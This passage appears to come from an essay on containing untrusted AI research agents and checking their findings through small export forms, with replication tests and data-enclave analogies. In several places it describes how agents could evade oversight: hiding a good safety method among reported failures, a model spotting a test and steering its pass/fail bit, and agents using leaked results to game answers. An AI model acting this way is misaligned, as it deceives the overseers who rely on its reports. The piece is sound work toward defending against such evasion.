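The team can make all ten runs at once if it has enough chips. With eight chips per run, the learning-rate test would take about 17 hours, and the whole process would take around three days including the engineer's work. At that rate, an operator who settles each claim before reading the next form, as the low-bandwidth Oracle design requires, could handle only about 80 claims in a working year. Handling several at a time would be faster but less safe.

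In the meantime, the agents can keep working with an unconfirmed finding inside the contained environment. People outside have to wait, and a finding may lose its value before they get it. Prime Intellect's agents held the contest record in May at 2,930 steps, and by August the latest claim was 2,600. The wait could be much longer for the largest experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, so repeating a run of that size on similar hardware would take at least three months.

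## Results that cannot be remade from a specification

An operator with enough money and patience could repeat even a three-month training run. Other findings face obstacles other than money. The form may be too small to hold what makes the finding valuable, the result may have depended on chance, or there may be no experiment to repeat. The table sorts these findings by their main obstacle, though many face more than one.

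| Finding | Main obstacle | Would cheaper compute or better trusted models remove it? | Best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, dataset or dictionary that is valuable in itself | Information | Often, if a short recipe exists | Rebuild it from the recipe |
| Claim about one model that exists only inside | Information | No | Send a test in |
| Single very large run | Compute | Yes, but later runs will be larger | Replicate a smaller version |
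| Result of a lucky seed | Randomness | Cheaper compute would | Replicate the distribution of outcomes |
| Result that depends on an unrecorded detail | Information | Better models might guess the detail | Keep it inside until someone finds the detail |
| Rare event, or behaviour of a large population of agents | Randomness and compute | Only if the team can recreate the conditions | Query the records inside |
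| Failed search | Compute | Partly, but searches will grow too | Spot checks |
| Argument with no experiment | No test | Compute wouldn't; better models might help | Replicate the parts that rest on data |

The table omits findings that would be dangerous to recreate, such as a working computer worm, because the operator should discard them no matter how easy they are to replicate.

### Models, datasets and dictionaries

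Sometimes the main result of a project is the thing the researchers made. NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples in a guide for authors. The Segment Anything paper of 2023 is mainly about one trained model, which divides images into their parts, and the ImageNet paper of 2009 is mainly about a large database of images. Someone who received only a page describing the model or the database would still not have it.

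A trained model is often easier to replace than a dataset. If the agents used public data and a short recipe, the trusted team needs only enough compute to train its own version. A dataset is harder to replace when it results from many separate judgments. Suppose the agents read ten million documents and kept a million. Even with the best possible compression, listing the ones they kept takes about 4.7 million bits, or about 29,000 forms of 160 bits each.

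If the agents followed a rule that fits in a sentence, though, a trusted language model could apply it to the same documents. The model would select somewhat different documents, so the team would have to check that they work as well for training. More capable trusted models could follow subtler rules, so the form would need to contain less information.

Researchers have measured how much of a learned dictionary they can reproduce from a specification. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features, each a direction in the space of possible states. The full list of features is the dictionary, which researchers use to interpret the model.

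Describing even one feature from scratch takes a lot of information. Suppose a copy counts as the same feature if the cosine of the angle θ between the two directions is at least 0.7. In a space of d dimensions, the fraction of all directions that are this close to a given one is roughly

(sin θ)^(d − 1)

For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, this is about 1 in 2³⁷³. Someone with no idea where to look would need over 370 bits of information to find one feature, and about six million bits to find all 16,384 features in a dictionary.

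The trusted team doesn't need those bits if it has the same language model and can train its own dictionary. But the new dictionary can turn out quite different. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features for a part of the Llama 3 8B model, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features.

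Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. At the cosine threshold of 0.7, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The ones that rarely reappeared mattered much less. Removing them did little damage to the dictionary's description of the model, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. Many of these unstable features responded only to word fragments or punctuation.

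A trusted team that retrains a dictionary will therefore probably recover the useful part. It could also train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, and after a little more training their dictionaries described GPT-2 nearly as well as ordinary ones. The team may never see a particular unstable feature again, but it can still replicate a claim about the unstable features as a group, because those in each dictionary span much the same lower-dimensional subspace.

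### Smaller versions of large runs

If a run is too large to repeat, the trusted team can look for a smaller experiment that supports the same claim, as Salunkhe and colleagues did for every paper in their benchmark. They point out that papers usually emphasise their largest model or full set of tests even when a smaller experiment would support the claim. An operator could ask the agents to name such an experiment on the form.

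The team then has to decide what counts as success, since a smaller model won't give the same numbers. Falck and colleagues asked agents to redo experiments with very little compute. They had a language model write the marking criteria for each task without seeing the original figure, so the criteria would reflect the paper's claim and not its exact values. One criterion was whether the smaller experiment still tested what the paper described.

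Some effects don't exist at small scale. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Methods can also work on small models and fail on larger ones, so whether a small replication passes or fails, it is only a partial guide to results at larger scale.

Cheaper compute will eventually make any particular run affordable. If the price halves every two years, an operator could afford a run that now costs 100 times its limit after about 13 years, but by then the agents will be making much larger runs. Extra compute also doesn't help a team that can't use it. In the benchmark's most expensive category, agents could spend up to 96 hours per paper on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. They used about 6% of that time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts.

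### Luck and missing details

Suppose one training run in 50 produces a model with some unusual ability, and the agents report the run where it appeared. A trusted team that makes ten runs has only an 18% chance of seeing it. Exporting the seed wouldn't help much, because the team's own code would use the same number to make different random choices.

The agents should instead report how often the ability appears. The trusted team can test a claim of "about 2% of runs" by making 150 runs, of which about three should show the ability. Cheaper compute makes that many runs feasible. If people want the unusual model itself, the team can keep training new models until one has the ability, which would take 50 runs on average.

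Some methods are designed to depend less on luck. One of the best methods in the study by Wen and colleagues trains with 16 different seeds and combines the predictions, ignoring the most extreme. A trusted team can replicate that method with any 16 seeds.

An unrecorded detail is harder to deal with, because more runs won't reveal it. Falck and colleagues describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, and a form loses far more. The best remedy is to record everything as it happens. Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist project, which automated experiments on yeast genes two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and their origins in a machine-readable format. They call the prompts and context given to today's agents "the unlogged variable". A recorder in the contained environment could save these too, and the trusted team could then request the entries it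 needs.

### Events known only from records

The agents' own behaviour may be an important finding, and no written specification can make the same events happen again. For example, investigators had to reconstruct the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from transcripts.

A trusted team could try to recreate the conditions and count how often something similar happens, but this may take an enormous amount of compute. If one in a thousand populations of 1,200 agents starts an attack, the team would need to run about 3,000 populations, or 3.6 million agents, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. Smaller populations would need less compute but might never behave this way. If the event depended on something external, such as a website flaw that has since been fixed, no amount of compute would reproduce it.

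The alternative is to leave the records inside and send in a program that counts the relevant events. Its output could be one of four ranges, such as none, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, or 100 and over, which takes two bits. The records have to come from a recorder that the agents can't alter, or the count will be worthless.

### Failed searches

NeurIPS now lets authors label a paper as a negative result. The two examples it gives would pose no special problem for a trusted team, because each argument fits in a paper and others can check it. One is a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. The other combines experiments with theory to show that the usual explanations of why neural networks generalize are inadequate.

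Some negative results are difficult to confirm, such as a report that the agents tried 700 schedules and none worked. Full confirmation means running all 700 again. If the team tests 20 at random and none works, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the schedules work. But if the agents are hiding a single good one, the team has less than a 3% chance of picking it. Agents who wanted to keep people from discovering an effective safety method could hide it in a long list of failures.

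Honest agents can also give up on good ideas too early. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores badly because training became unstable. An automatic search based only on scores might abandon the whole approach, whereas someone who reads the training logs could fix the settings and try again. The operator should therefore use a reported failure only to decide what to try first, not to rule out an approach.

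Wen and colleagues value the agents' records of failed attempts because human researchers usually publish only what worked. They suggest using the records to train future agents and to help other researchers avoid the same mistakes. Under the specification strategy, only agents inside the contained environment could use the records this way.

### Arguments

A purely conceptual argument is hard to replicate because there is no test to run. Agents can avoid this problem if they can turn the argument into a formal proof, but few arguments about policy or safety are precise enough for that.

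Many arguments contain something a team can re-run. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) classified 191 position papers from two leading machine learning conferences. The most common type rested on measurements. Another 44 papers, or 23%, criticised existing benchmarks. Only three released a new dataset, and none released a trained model.

Confirming a paper's measurements doesn't establish the rest of its argument. One position paper in the NeurIPS guide argues that graph learning, the study of networks such as social connections or molecules, will lose relevance because its benchmarks are poor. A trusted team could show that the benchmarks are poor, but no experiment available today would show that the field will lose relevance. Cheaper compute won't change this. Better models might help people find mistakes in an argument, if the models themselves are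 trustworthy. Until then, the operator can let a few people read the argument as unverified advice, or discard it.

### Sending a test in

Suppose the agents report that a model they trained refuses nearly all harmful requests. If the trusted team follows the same recipe and gets a model that doesn't, the original may still behave as claimed. The team can check the claim only by testing the original model.

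The operator could copy the model to an isolated machine that the agents can't alter, then draw 300 new requests and run the test with its own software. Only a pass or a fail would leave the machine. If passing requires refusing all 300 requests, a model that complies with 1% of such requests has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that complies with 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Each test releases one bit of information, and a model that recognises the test can control that bit. The operator should also keep the results from the agents, which could otherwise use them to work out the answers, as they did in the weak-to-strong study.

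Medical researchers and economists have used a similar arrangement for years to study confidential records. Bennett Institute (2025) describes OpenSAFELY, its platform for research on patients' GP records in England. Researchers write their programs at home using randomly generated dummy data. The platform runs the finished program on the real records, which never leave the secure data centre. Researchers can see the resulting tables and graphs in a restricted viewer called Airlock. At least two trained people must approve anything that leaves.

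The US Census Bureau publishes an artificial version of a dataset that links survey answers to tax and benefit records, with every value replaced by a draw from a statistical model. According to the bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, researchers can submit a program that runs without errors on the artificial data, and staff will run it on the real data and review the output. A simple request takes at least seven business days. The bureau also limits how much output it will check for each project, which is a practical version of a bit budget.

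The dummy data can only partly replace the real data. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, compared 94 estimates from the dummy data with the same estimates from the real data. About 63% led to the same statistical conclusion. Another 33% missed a relationship in the real data, and 4% indicated one that was absent or ran in the opposite direction. An operator could likewise develop its tests on a harmless model outside, but it would still have to run them on the agents' model to learn anything about that model.

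The work seems manageable. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers get most results within a week. If two people each spent 30 minutes on every export, 50 exports a day would take 50 hours, or the work of six or seven full-time staff. Running the tests could take longer. Stanley and Totty report that researchers' programs often broke on the bureau's machines because of missing components or different software versions.

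An even narrower option is to release only a measure of how well the artificial and real results agree. Stanley and Totty call this verification and note that it still takes staff time and reveals some private information. Lin and Reiter (2025), in *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates*, also warn that such measures leak information about the confidential records.

Data enclaves protect against a different danger. Their records are honest, and their checkers look for results that might identify someone. In a contained environment, the contents may be deceptive, and a checker can't tell a forged pass from a real one, so the operator has to run the test on its own machine with its own software. The rules about output may also need to change. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* requires researchers to suppress small numbers because a count of one or two could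 identify a patient, but an operator looking for rare misbehaviour needs those numbers.

### Using the artifact inside, or giving it up

A model that passes its test can help people outside without being exported. The agents can use it, or a dataset or dictionary they have made, to find other results that do fit on a form. For example, they might use their dictionary to discover that a language model represents dates in a particular way, and the trusted team could then look for the same pattern with its own dictionary. Only the form leaves, so the capacity limit stays the same.

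This works well for research tools and badly for products. If the agents train a model that diagnoses disease very well, doctors can't use it while it stays inside. The operator could release its answers, but a year of written diagnoses would carry far more information than a year of forms. Limiting each answer to, for example, one of ten diagnoses would take about 3.3 bits per patient, but a million patients a year would still produce about 3.3 million bits, and people would act on every answer.

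The operator then has to choose between discarding the model and exporting it after the most thorough checks available. Discarding makes sense if a mistake would be disastrous, or if people could develop something similar within a year or two. Even if the operator discards the model, it has learned that such a model is possible, which may make it worthwhile for a trusted team to build one from scratch.

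### How common these findings are

The best available figures come from Salunkhe and colleagues. Before building their benchmark, they used an AI classifier to sort NeurIPS 2025 papers by what the authors had released. The classifier fully verified 687 of a sample of 1,000.

| What the paper offers | Share of 687 papers |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% |
| Code and data | 44% |
| Data, but no code | 13% |
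| Essential material unavailable | 5% |
| No experiments | 5% |

About 90% of the papers therefore contain an experiment that an outsider could at least attempt. This is an upper limit on the share a form could cover, because the classifier didn't identify papers whose real value was in a model or dataset. NeurIPS doesn't give the share of submissions in each of its new contribution types, but it expects most to be of the general type.

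As a rough guess, the main claim of about three in four published machine learning papers could be written on a form. Perhaps one in ten papers is valuable mostly for a model, dataset or other artifact, and about one in twenty has no experiment. The rest would fall into the other classes, with few in each.

A company's own agents would probably produce a mix of findings that is harder to remake from a specification. They would study unreleased models, do larger runs and record all their failed searches, most of which never become papers. An operator could test this by requiring the agents to give every finding a three-bit label for one of the eight classes in the first table, and having staff check a sample of the labels.
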